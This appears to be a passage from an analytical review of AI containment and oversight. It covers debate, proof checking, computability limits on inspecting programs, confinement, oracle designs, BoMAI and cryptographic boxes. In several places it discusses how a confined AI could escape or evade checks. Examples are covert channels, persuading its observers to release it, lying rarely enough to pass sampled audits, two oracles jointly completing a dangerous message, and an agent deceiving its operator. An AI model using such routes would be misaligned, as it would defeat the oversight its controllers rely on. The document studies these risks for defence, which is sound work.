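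These results are encouraging, but the judges' main handicap was that they hadn't read the story, and the debaters could quote it to them. The experiments therefore tested a gap in information more than a gap in intelligence. Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate clearly improved on the judge's unaided answers when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

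The theory also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes on the final step. The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that a debater might sway a human judge just by making more factual claims.

### Proofs that no person can read

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small part of its software, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The kernel does much less than the mind that found the proof, because it only has to check the steps.

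OpenAI's recent work shows the difference this makes. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, announced a large collection of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

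Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's collection had Lean proofs by late November. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the others may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. People have to check the proofs that aren't in Lean by hand, and they work much more slowly than the model that wrote the proofs.

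The most extreme case so far came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in it on the basis of four checks:

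- Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

The last check matters because Lean, like other software, has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes. A clever enough prover might look for a bug that lets a false proof through, but finding one proof that fooled several different checkers would be much harder. The volunteers also checked an exported copy that could not run as a program, in case the original files contained malicious code.

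People can now verify a proof without understanding it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. He also drafted a 265-page explanation for human readers with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Mathematicians therefore have very strong evidence that the theorem is true, but most of them don't yet know why.

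### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A kernel checks the formal proof it receives, which may not be the argument that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\geq-1$. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because it gives -1 instead of 1 at $x=0$. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it.

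Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At one point the written paper states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. They say the Lean code doesn't establish that the written proof is right, but they don't claim the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

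A mistake in the question is more serious. Suppose a programmer asks a machine for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof will pass any checker. She also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to spot, but a requirement for power station software may run to thousands of lines, and a machine trying to mislead her could search it for gaps she had missed. If she asks the machine to confirm that the requirement matches her intentions, she again gets an answer she can't verify with a proof checker, because her intentions aren't written in a formal language such as Lean.

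Answers about the physical world also have to be checked against measurements. An engineer can check a proof that a bridge will carry a certain load, but the proof concerns a mathematical model of the bridge. If the steel is weaker than the model assumes, the bridge may collapse even though the proof is correct. Only measurements can show whether the steel is as strong as the model assumes, however intelligent the prover is.

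Acting on a true answer to a well-stated question can still cause harm. A doctor might ask for a substance that kills a certain bacterium and receive conclusive evidence that bleach does. She knows bleach is poisonous and won't prescribe it. But if the answer is an unfamiliar molecule that kills the bacterium and slowly damages the liver, the evidence she asked for won't show the damage. She would have to ask about the liver too, and about every other harm that matters, including those she hasn't thought of.

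## What computability theory says about containment

People could inspect a machine's program before running it, rather than check its answers one at a time, and refuse to run it if it would do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no inspection procedure can be perfect, and conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their proof is valid, but their conclusion goes well beyond what it shows. The proof builds on a theorem about ordinary computer programs that Alan Turing discovered in 1936.

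### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses this example and reports no known counterexample below $4\times10^{18}$. So nobody knows whether the program would ever stop.

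The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program, $H$, could. We could then write another program, $G$, that takes the text of a program and uses $H$ to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. $G$ goes into an endless loop if $H$ outputs yes, and stops at once if $H$ outputs no.

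When $G$ is given its own text, it loops forever if $H$ predicts that it will stop, and stops if $H$ predicts that it will loop forever. $H$ is wrong either way, so it can't exist. The controller that read a forecast and sent the photon to the other detector worked the same way.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly in every case. Some program still answers each particular case correctly. For example, a given program either stops on a given input or doesn't, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right about it. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops.

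Greater cleverness would not help. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* argues that, as far as physicists know, no physical process can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. If so, any ideal problem-solver that someone could build would be unable to solve the halting problem too. (AIXI is exempt only because no computer can run it.)

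### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose we want a checker that tells whether any program doubles its input. For any program $T$ and input $I$, we can write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$, ignores the result, and then doubles its own input. The new program doubles every number if $T$ stops on $I$, and otherwise never produces an output. A perfect checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

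Rice's theorem extends this result to every property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input.

Many useful questions fail the first condition. For example, anyone can count a program's lines to check whether it has fewer than 100, or run it on a particular input for a million steps to see whether it stops in that time.

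### The proof that harm is undecidable

The journal version, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues' *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), gives the same proof as the preprint. The argument has six steps:

1. A perfect inspector would be a program that always stops and correctly says whether a program $R$ will harm people when it runs on input $D$.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then carries out an instruction that harms people.
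3. Running $T$ on $I$ harms nobody by itself, so the new program does harm exactly when $T$ stops.
4. The inspector's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether $T$ stops on $I$.
5. No program can reveal this for every $T$ and $I$, so there is no perfect inspector.
6. A superintelligence can run any program, and its input can be as complex as the state of the world. Therefore nobody can compute how to contain it.

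The first five steps are correct. The third assumes that a computation can run in isolation without affecting anyone, so the proof can hardly show that isolation fails. Whether a real machine could stay isolated is a separate question about hardware and people.

The sixth step does not follow, because a machine that can run every program need not do harm when one of them stops. A machine could run any program it receives and display the result without its own code ever using the harmful instruction. It would meet the condition in step six, yet an inspector that always answers "harmless" would be right about it for every input. The conclusion would hold for a machine that obeyed every instruction in its input, including the harmful one, but a superintelligence need not work that way.

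Alfonseca and colleagues also say that an inspector would have to simulate the program, but reading the code is often enough. In their model, a program without the harmful instruction is harmless.

### What the theorem leaves open

The result depends on an unusually strict definition of containment. A machine counts as containable only if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. A sealed vault therefore fails to contain a machine, because it blocks harmless actions as well as harmful ones, even though a vault that holds does contain the machine in the sense defined at the start.

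An inspector that may reject harmless programs can avoid ever accepting a harmful one. The simplest such inspector rejects everything, and a more useful one accepts only programs it can prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that inspectors could make errors arbitrarily rare, but say the error rate must stay above zero. They do not mention that all the remaining errors can be false alarms.

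The proof doesn't depend on superintelligence either. The program in step two can be a few lines long and need not be clever. If we replace "harm people" with "delete a file", the same argument shows that no perfect inspector exists for programs that delete files. The paper points out that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and are confident for practical purposes that a phone app won't start a nuclear war. It leaves open whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and says that computability theory can't settle this.

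The paper illustrates the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny idealised computers that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When it appeared, nobody knew whether about 40 of the machines with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine that stops runs for more than 47,176,870 steps, the record already known. People now know which of the nearly 17 trillion possible machines of this size stop. The general problem is still undecidable, so nobody can extend the method to machines of every size.

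On its own, the title suggests that no precaution could contain a superintelligence. The abstracts are more qualified. The 2016 version says that "such containment" is impossible, and the 2021 version narrows this to "total containment", which is still accurate only under the definition above.

Both versions also claim that we may never know when superintelligence has arrived, because Rice's theorem makes "displays superintelligence" undecidable. They omit the theorem's first condition, that the property must depend only on a program's answers. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* objects that intelligence probably depends on speed too, since few people would have been as impressed by ChatGPT if it had taken a year to reply. If so, Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly. A perfect test for intelligence may still be impossible, because some questions outside Rice's theorem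 are undecidable too.

### Inspectors that may refuse

A practical inspector has to admit the programs that people need and keep out the harmful ones. It doesn't have to be right about every other program. In Pérez-Acle's notation, $P$ is the set of safe programs, $O$ is the set that the inspector is obliged to admit, and $A$ is the set that it does admit. The requirement is

$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P.$$

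An inspector that always reaches a verdict can meet this requirement exactly when some decidable set contains $O$ and is contained in $P$. If $O$ contains every safe program, then $A$ must equal $P$, which is impossible because the halting problem makes $P$ undecidable. If $O$ is smaller, a suitable set may well exist.

One way to get such a set is to restrict the programming language. If the number of times each loop runs must be fixed before it starts, every program stops. The Linux operating system does something similar for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside its core. A verifier rejects any program it can't prove safe, including some that are harmless.

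Even if programs are required to stop, no general method can determine whether a program would cause harm on some input. Consider a program that receives a number $n$, runs another program $T$ for $n$ steps, and opens a safe if $T$ has stopped by then. It always finishes, so an inspector can test it on any particular $n$. But determining whether any $n$ would open the safe means determining whether $T$ ever stops, which is the halting problem. The inspector therefore has to limit the possible inputs, check each one as it arrives, or find a proof that covers them all.

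Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 to avoid undecidability by building AI only from machines that are guaranteed to halt. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that no program can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. The argument uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which says that no program can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an inspector could check any one finite system by exhaustive search, although the search may take far too long. The search time is the more serious objection, because engineers need a guarantee only for the systems they intend to build.

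A program can also come with a proof that it obeys the rules, so that the inspector only has to check the proof, as Lean's kernel does in mathematics. Pérez-Acle shows that every such inspector rejects some harmless programs, and constructs one. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the inspector would accept, and if it finds one, it opens the safe. An inspector that never approves an unsafe program can't accept any such proof, so the search never succeeds and the program is harmless. The program is only slightly longer than the inspector's code, but nobody needs to run it, so rejecting it does no harm.

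Alfonseca and colleagues argue that verifiable programs are too limited for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but their theorem doesn't support this claim. It shows that some safe programs have no proof of safety that an inspector could find, but not whether those include the programs useful for such problems.

### Which rules can evidence confirm?

Pérez-Acle assumes that programs can express any computation, that they have unlimited time and memory, and that every verdict needs finite evidence which a machine can check. For three simple rules, the main theorem says whether some procedure could eventually confirm every violation, or every case of compliance, without ever being wrong:

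| Rule | Violations | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program ever opens the safe, anyone who watches long enough will see it happen, but no amount of watching can show that it never will. A leak is harder to confirm, because a program that has published a line when the secret is 0 but not when it is 1 may be leaking the secret or may just be slower in the second case.

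Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the construction for the safe comes from Alfonseca and colleagues. Pérez-Acle's additions include the comparison between confirming violations and confirming compliance, and an exact account of which rules about visible behaviour allow confirmation. These are the rules that a finite record of events can settle for good. An example is "Publish a signed statement before doing anything else", because nothing the program does later can undo its compliance. Rule-makers who want certainty can therefore try to replace "never" and "always" with something the program must visibly do first.

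Time limits make all three rules decidable. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum, for example, limits how much computing each transaction can use. If the limit is $T$ steps, an inspector can run the program for $T$ steps and see what happens. But a short program can run the inspector on its own code and then do the opposite of what the inspector predicts, so any inspector that finishes well before the limit will be wrong about that program. An inspector that is right about every program must therefore sometimes do nearly as much work as running the program to the limit. In those cases, inspection saves little computing over running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden action.

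This is also why it doesn't help much that real computers are finite. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has $2^{300}$ possible states, and in the worst case a perfect inspector would need roughly that many steps.

Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30 percent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, the longest tested, but a 128-step test missed none at any length. In another experiment, eight inspectors each faced a program written to defeat it. Only the inspector that ran the program for the whole time limit was ever right. Containing a hostile superintelligence would be more like the second experiment than the first, and inspectors would have to reject whatever they could not verify.

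### Checking actions instead of programs

An inspector can avoid predicting a program by checking each action when the program requests it. Operating systems already work this way, since a program must ask the system before it can open a file. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) recommends the same design for AI agents, in which the code can compute anything but can affect the world only by sending requests through a gate. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the gate from checking whether a request has the necessary permission, because the gate examines the request, not the program behind it.

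A permitted request can still do harm. An agent allowed to query a database and visit web pages could retrieve private data and then put that data in the address of a page it visits. A gate that checks only permissions might approve both steps. McCann acknowledges that perfect enforcement does not correct a bad policy.

All these methods depend on a definition of harm. The proofs treat harm as a single labelled instruction, such as opening the safe, but in practice the same email may be harmless to one reader and ruinous to another, and the sender may not know which. An inspector would need facts about the world that it may not have, and forecasts that chaos may make impossible. These obstacles would remain even if someone found a way around the halting problem.

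### Systems that change themselves

A certificate for a program may no longer apply once the system rewrites itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an automated gate that must accept every update that improves a system and reject all others. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed test, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program scores 0, and the proposed replacement first runs the gate on itself. If the gate accepts it, the replacement outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects it, the replacement outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is wrong in both cases.

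Moser and colleagues say that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. In their second theorem, the gate has to find only one improvement among the proposals, and it may read the code that generates them. It still can't always succeed, because the generator can offer one candidate that works only if the gate doesn't choose it, along with others that never work. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help either, if it must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs.

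The guarantees return if the gate tests a limited number of proposals for a limited time. The trick then fails, because a candidate that ran the whole gate inside itself would exceed the time limit. But these guarantees cover only what the gate measures. In this small version of a construction by Moser and colleagues, a system has six tasks and the gate counts only those that it solves within the limit:

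| Version | Solved in time | Solved late | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update because the first column keeps rising, while the number of tasks the system can solve at all falls from six to three. This failure involves no self-reference or hostile proposer, so it seems more relevant to practice than the impossibility theorems. Testing occasionally with a longer limit would reveal it.

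These theorems don't apply to human reviewers because the definition of a gate covers only automatic procedures. This exclusion doesn't show that a person would judge the updates any better.

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a safe system will remain safe after its next update. Let $\Phi$ be an update rule that turns program $x$ into program $\Phi(x)$. The theorem assumes that the rule's effect depends only on what $x$ computes, that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and stays unsafe, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under these assumptions, no program can determine for every $x$ whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

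The paper then concludes that nobody can compute whether the next update will keep a program safe, even if the program is known to be safe now. Its own example shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the update deletes every answer except the one for input 0. The update makes every safe program unsafe, so a checker that always predicts a loss of safety is right about all of them. The conclusion does hold for some other update rules. For example, the updated program might first search for an input to which the old one answers 0, and continue as before only if it finds one. No checker can tell in every case whether that search will succeed.

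A system can keep changing what it computes and still have a lasting safety certificate, contrary to a broader claim in the paper. For example, an update that adds 1 to every answer changes the program each time, but a program that answers every input will still do so after any number of these updates. Engineers could allow only kinds of updates that they have proved harmless. The Gödel machine, a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, similarly rewrites its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Moser and colleagues point out that any such machine must miss infinitely many real improvements.

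Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor capable of checking a general AI must itself be a general AI, which needs its own supervisor, and so on. The theorem assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself, but people could leave a proof checker unchanged. Lean's kernel and the verifiers in interactive proofs also check the work of provers much stronger than themselves. The paper argues more convincingly that a system can behave well on any finite set of test inputs and badly on all the others. That limits inspectors that only watch behaviour, but an inspector that reads the code can sometimes establish what a program does on every input.

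### Yampolskiy's claim that AI is uncontrollable

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the broader claim that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. In 2012 he advised never letting such a system out of confinement. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Yampolskiy later introduced the term "unverifiability" to mean that proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents cannot be fully verified. He also raised the problem that every verifier needs another to verify it.

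In a 2020 paper on controllability, Yampolskiy argues that complete control by command is impossible. Suppose someone orders a machine to disobey. If it obeys, it is disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has failed to carry out the order. So no machine can follow every possible order, but neither could a perfectly loyal servant. The argument doesn't show that the machine could leave a locked room or resist being switched off.

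The theorems support part of Yampolskiy's case. No procedure can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones, and adding more automatic verifiers won't change that. But the theorems don't show that any particular machine is unsafe, or that people could never build one with a proof of safety. For his wider claim, Yampolskiy also relies on the argument that people can't predict or understand a machine much cleverer than they are. That argument has the limits described earlier for Deep Blue and Stockfish, whose moves people can't predict but whose effects stay on the board.

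His standard of full control matters most if a single failure would be fatal. People accept unverified software in phones partly because they can survive its mistakes and correct them. If they could not recover from a superintelligence's first serious mistake, even a small chance of error might be too much. This is a strong reason for caution, but it depends on how likely and how harmful a failure would be, and computability theory provides no way to estimate either.

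## Whether a confined system could stay confined

Even if nobody can certify that a program is harmless, people might still run it somewhere it can't do harm, such as a sealed vault with no network connection. If nothing ever leaves the vault, the machine is safe but useless, because even if it found a cure for every disease, nobody would know. To benefit from the machine, people have to take out its answers, and any useful answer will affect what they do next. A clever machine might therefore choose its answers for the effect they would have.

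### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists encountered this dilemma long before anyone could build a machine clever enough to be dangerous. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. A tax program, for example, needs the customer's income and might secretly send it to the program's owner. The customer might never discover this leak, although they would notice a wrong answer.

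Lampson's simple rule for preventing all leaks is that the program must keep no data between uses and never call any other program. He considered the rule impractical, because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. The program's owner also has to see the bill. If the bill can be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, the program can use it to report which of 1,024 income brackets the customer belongs to. The customer can prevent this by working out the bill in advance from published prices.

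Other channels were never meant for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the rest of the computer. The operating system could disguise that effect by making the program run at a set pace. Since this may be inefficient, Lampson suggested that some customers might prefer to accept a small leak and limit its size. He doubted there would ever be a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. But confinement doesn't require predicting what the program will do, so the halting problem doesn't prevent it.

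Lampson's customer can safely read the program's output, because the only danger is that the program will leak the customer's information to its owner. A hostile superintelligence endangers the customer, and its output may be the most dangerous channel.

### A simulated world

In 2010 Chalmers considered a stricter form of confinement. People would create the machine inside a simulated world, where it could not act on ours, and study it before deciding whether to release it. He called this ideal the "leakproof singularity" and concluded that it was impossible, or at least pointless. As soon as people look into the simulation, information leaks out and affects them. A machine that understood its observers could use its behavior to persuade them to release it.

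People would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well. They could keep all human writing out of the simulation, although its design might still contain clues about its designers. Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed, but that the method was still worth using with earlier, weaker machines.

His conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. With few enough clues about people, even an ideal problem-solver would be no better at finding a persuasive message than the visitor was at finding the safe's random code. But nobody knows how few that is, and a machine that knows nothing about our world can't help with most of our problems, although it could still prove theorems. The dilemma therefore applies to the machine's inputs as well as its outputs.

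### Machines that only answer questions

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed a less isolated design called an oracle, a confined AI that only answers questions. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, identifies the human reader as the weak point. The machine could promise a world without poverty or disease in return for its freedom, or offer a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. The paper still recommends physical barriers, because they leave the machine with fewer ways out. It also argues that a safe oracle should be easier to design than a safe AI that acts freely, because people with opposing values could agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately, even though they would disagree about what a free AI should do.

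The paper suggests checking a random sample of the oracle's answers after it has given them, so that it can't be honest only when someone is checking. If it lied 1 percent of the time, 300 checks would have only about a 5 percent chance of missing every lie. But a single lie might be enough for it to escape, and an oracle that lied once in a million answers would have a 99.9 percent chance of passing 1,000 checks.

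The paper also suggests limiting the oracle's answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". According to the paper, the risk grows with each further question and each extra answer option.

### Counting the possible answers

An answer of $k$ bits can be any one of $2^k$ messages. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, so there are two possible messages. A page of 3,000 characters, using only letters and spaces, can be any one of $27^{3000}$, or about $10^{4294}$. People can work out beforehand what they would do after a yes and after a no, and ask the question only if they could accept both results, but they can't do that for every possible page.

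This leads to a limit on the risk. Imagine that someone secretly replaces the machine with a fair coin, and the readers treat the coin's answers as the machine's. If the machine would have sent $b$ bits in total, the coin gives exactly the same answers with probability $2^{-b}$, and the readers then do exactly the same things. It follows that

$$P(\text{disaster}\mid\text{machine})\;\leq\;2^{b}\times P(\text{disaster}\mid\text{coin}).$$

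The machine can multiply the risk by at most $2^b$, however clever it is. For any number of questions, the table uses an invented probability of one in a billion that the coin's answers would lead to disaster.

| Yes-or-no questions | Possible series of answers | Highest possible risk with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1 in a million |
| 20 | About a million | About 1 in 1,000 |
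| 30 | About a billion | No useful limit |

Thirty yes-or-no answers give the machine as much choice as a single 30-bit message, so the guarantee soon becomes worthless as people ask more questions. The machine may not be able to use all of that choice, especially if people reset its memory after each answer, but the formula no longer rules that out.

The number of bits also doesn't determine how much harm each one can do. If a government has decided to launch its missiles if the machine answers yes, one bit is enough for a catastrophe, and flipping a coin instead of asking the machine would cause it half the time. $b$ has to include everything the machine can vary. If it can choose among 1,024 moments to answer, the timing adds ten bits. People can remove those bits by releasing every answer at a fixed time, much as Lampson's customer fixes the bill.

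Short answers can still be very useful. A chemist with 1,024 candidate drugs could ask which one to test first, and a good ten-bit answer might save her 1,023 tests. She would still test the drug as carefully as any other. There is therefore a middle ground between a useless machine and an uncontrolled one, because people can do much of the work themselves by preparing a safe list of options.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) warns against splitting a question in two to get around a limit on answer length. Suppose people trust any 5-bit answer, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. They have checked all 32 messages that each oracle can send, but not the 1,024 combinations, which may be dangerous even if each half is safe, just as two safe medicines may be dangerous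 together. The plan is safe if people can verify the first half and settle the first oracle's reward before they consult the second. Otherwise, both oracles might gain by completing a dangerous message.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Another approach is to remove the machine's reason for influencing people. An oracle that earns rewards for accurate forecasts has such a reason, because some forecasts make themselves true. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with fictional companies whose profits depend partly on what the oracle predicts. Suppose a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody sees a forecast. If people see a forecast of $o$, it will make

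$$0.7\times6+0.6\,o.$$

An oracle that scored points for accurate published forecasts would do best to predict 10.5, since $4.2+6.3=10.5$. The forecast would be perfectly accurate, but only because publishing it had raised the profit.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "counterfactual oracle", which earns points only for forecasts that nobody reads:

1. The oracle writes down its forecast.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the forecast, which it does with a small probability.
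3. If it hides the forecast, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the actual result and scores the oracle's accuracy.
4. If it doesn't, the system gives the oracle a score of zero and shuts it down. Only then do people read the forecast.

Let $F$ be the actual result, and let $I$ be 1 if the device hides the forecast and 0 otherwise. One suitable score is

$$-I\,(F-o)^2.$$

The forecast affects this score only when nobody reads it, so the oracle scores best by predicting the average expected result in that case. For the company above, it predicts 6.

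When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way, its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because publishing a forecast changed the profits. If people read a forecast of 6, for example, the company makes 7.8. This inaccuracy is a drawback for investors but an advantage for anyone who wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions they can then prevent from coming true.

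The design has several limits. The automatic scorer must be impossible to manipulate, and it can only score questions with a measurable result. To ask whether a treatment works, people must be willing to run the trial even when they can't see the forecast. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after the device hides the first one's answer, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The oracle also learns slowly. If the device hides one forecast in 100, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 lessons. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the hiding happens only in the imaginary world that the machine uses for planning.

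An oracle can do harm even when its score doesn't reward harm. An honest forecast might start a bank run even though the run did nothing to improve the oracle's score. If the oracle can answer only with a number, it has little choice of answer, since only one forecast gets the best expected score. If it could answer in prose, many wordings might score equally well, and the scoring would not penalize the harmful ones.

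### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that can hold a conversation but has no motive to escape. The agent, BoMAI, is related to Hutter's AIXI and, like AIXI, cannot be run in practice. It shares a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen, types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps.

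BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. Its actions cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward. Gaining power over the outside world therefore would not increase the reward it is maximising, even if it knew how to gain that power.

But the agent has to learn how its rewards work, and it might learn the wrong theory. One theory is that its reward is the number the operator enters. Another is that its reward is the number in a certain memory cell, which someone might alter after the operator has left. If nobody has ever altered the cell, both theories fit everything the agent has observed. An agent that believed the second theory could gain by tricking the operator into having someone alter the cell.

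Cohen and colleagues deal with this by choosing a prior that penalises memory. A theory that uses $\ell$ cells of memory to predict events during an episode has a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A theory in which outside events affect the current rewards has to model the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory than a theory of the room alone. If it takes 100 more cells and $\beta$ is one-half, this penalty makes it $2^{100}$ times less likely at the outset. Evidence that fits both theories equally well never changes those odds, as with the webcam and the two theories of gravity.

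They call a theory benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. Their main theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}P(\text{from some episode on, the agent's theory is always benign})=1.$$

With a severe enough penalty, the agent will almost certainly lose its incentive to affect the outside world eventually. It also provably comes to earn at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, who takes over in some episodes, less and less often, to show it what to do.

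The results depend on these assumptions:

- **Prior support.** The true theory of the agent's environment is one of those it considers. To make sure of this, the agent must consider so many theories that no real computer could run it.
- **Space requirements.** Any theory that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one.
- **Secure equipment.** Nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is shut.

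Only weak evidence supports the assumption that every harmful theory takes more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues looked at the better programs on a public leaderboard for learning agents and found that they used more memory in larger environments. This suggests that larger systems usually take more memory to model, but the assumption has to hold for every harmful theory.

The theorem also doesn't cover the episodes before the agent settles on a benign theory. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

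They accept that the agent may deceive the operator, since it is rewarded for convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. They don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the mistake and try again. This is too optimistic for some tasks. If the operator leaves with a convincing but faulty vaccine, it could injure many people before anyone finds the fault, even though the agent had no interest in injuring them.

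Even so, BoMAI is a good answer to Chalmers, whose prediction was about a superintelligence that wants to escape. If the assumptions hold, a machine can be extremely clever without wanting to escape.

### Running the machine under encryption

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposes a box for a machine that would try to escape. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data while they stay encrypted. In a very simple version, a shopkeeper wants a stranger to add 20 and 30 without learning either number. She adds 7 to the first and 5 to the second, keeps those two numbers secret, and hands over 27 and 35. The stranger returns 62, and she subtracts 12 to get 50. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry had recently shown was possible under a mathematical assumption, does this for any computation, including running an AI.

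Christiano argues for the box by contradiction. Suppose the encrypted machine could noticeably affect the outside world, through the computer's heat, radio waves or anything else. An observer could then tell it apart from an encrypted harmless program, which would mean the encryption had failed. So as long as the encryption holds, the machine can't send a signal through any channel, including those that Lampson feared nobody would think to list. The secret key still needs protection, because computations that use it might leak it.

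The encryption is secure only if a mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice, which nobody has proved. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) instead recommends secure multi-party computation, which doesn't need such an assumption and divides a computation among several parties, none of whom can see the whole.

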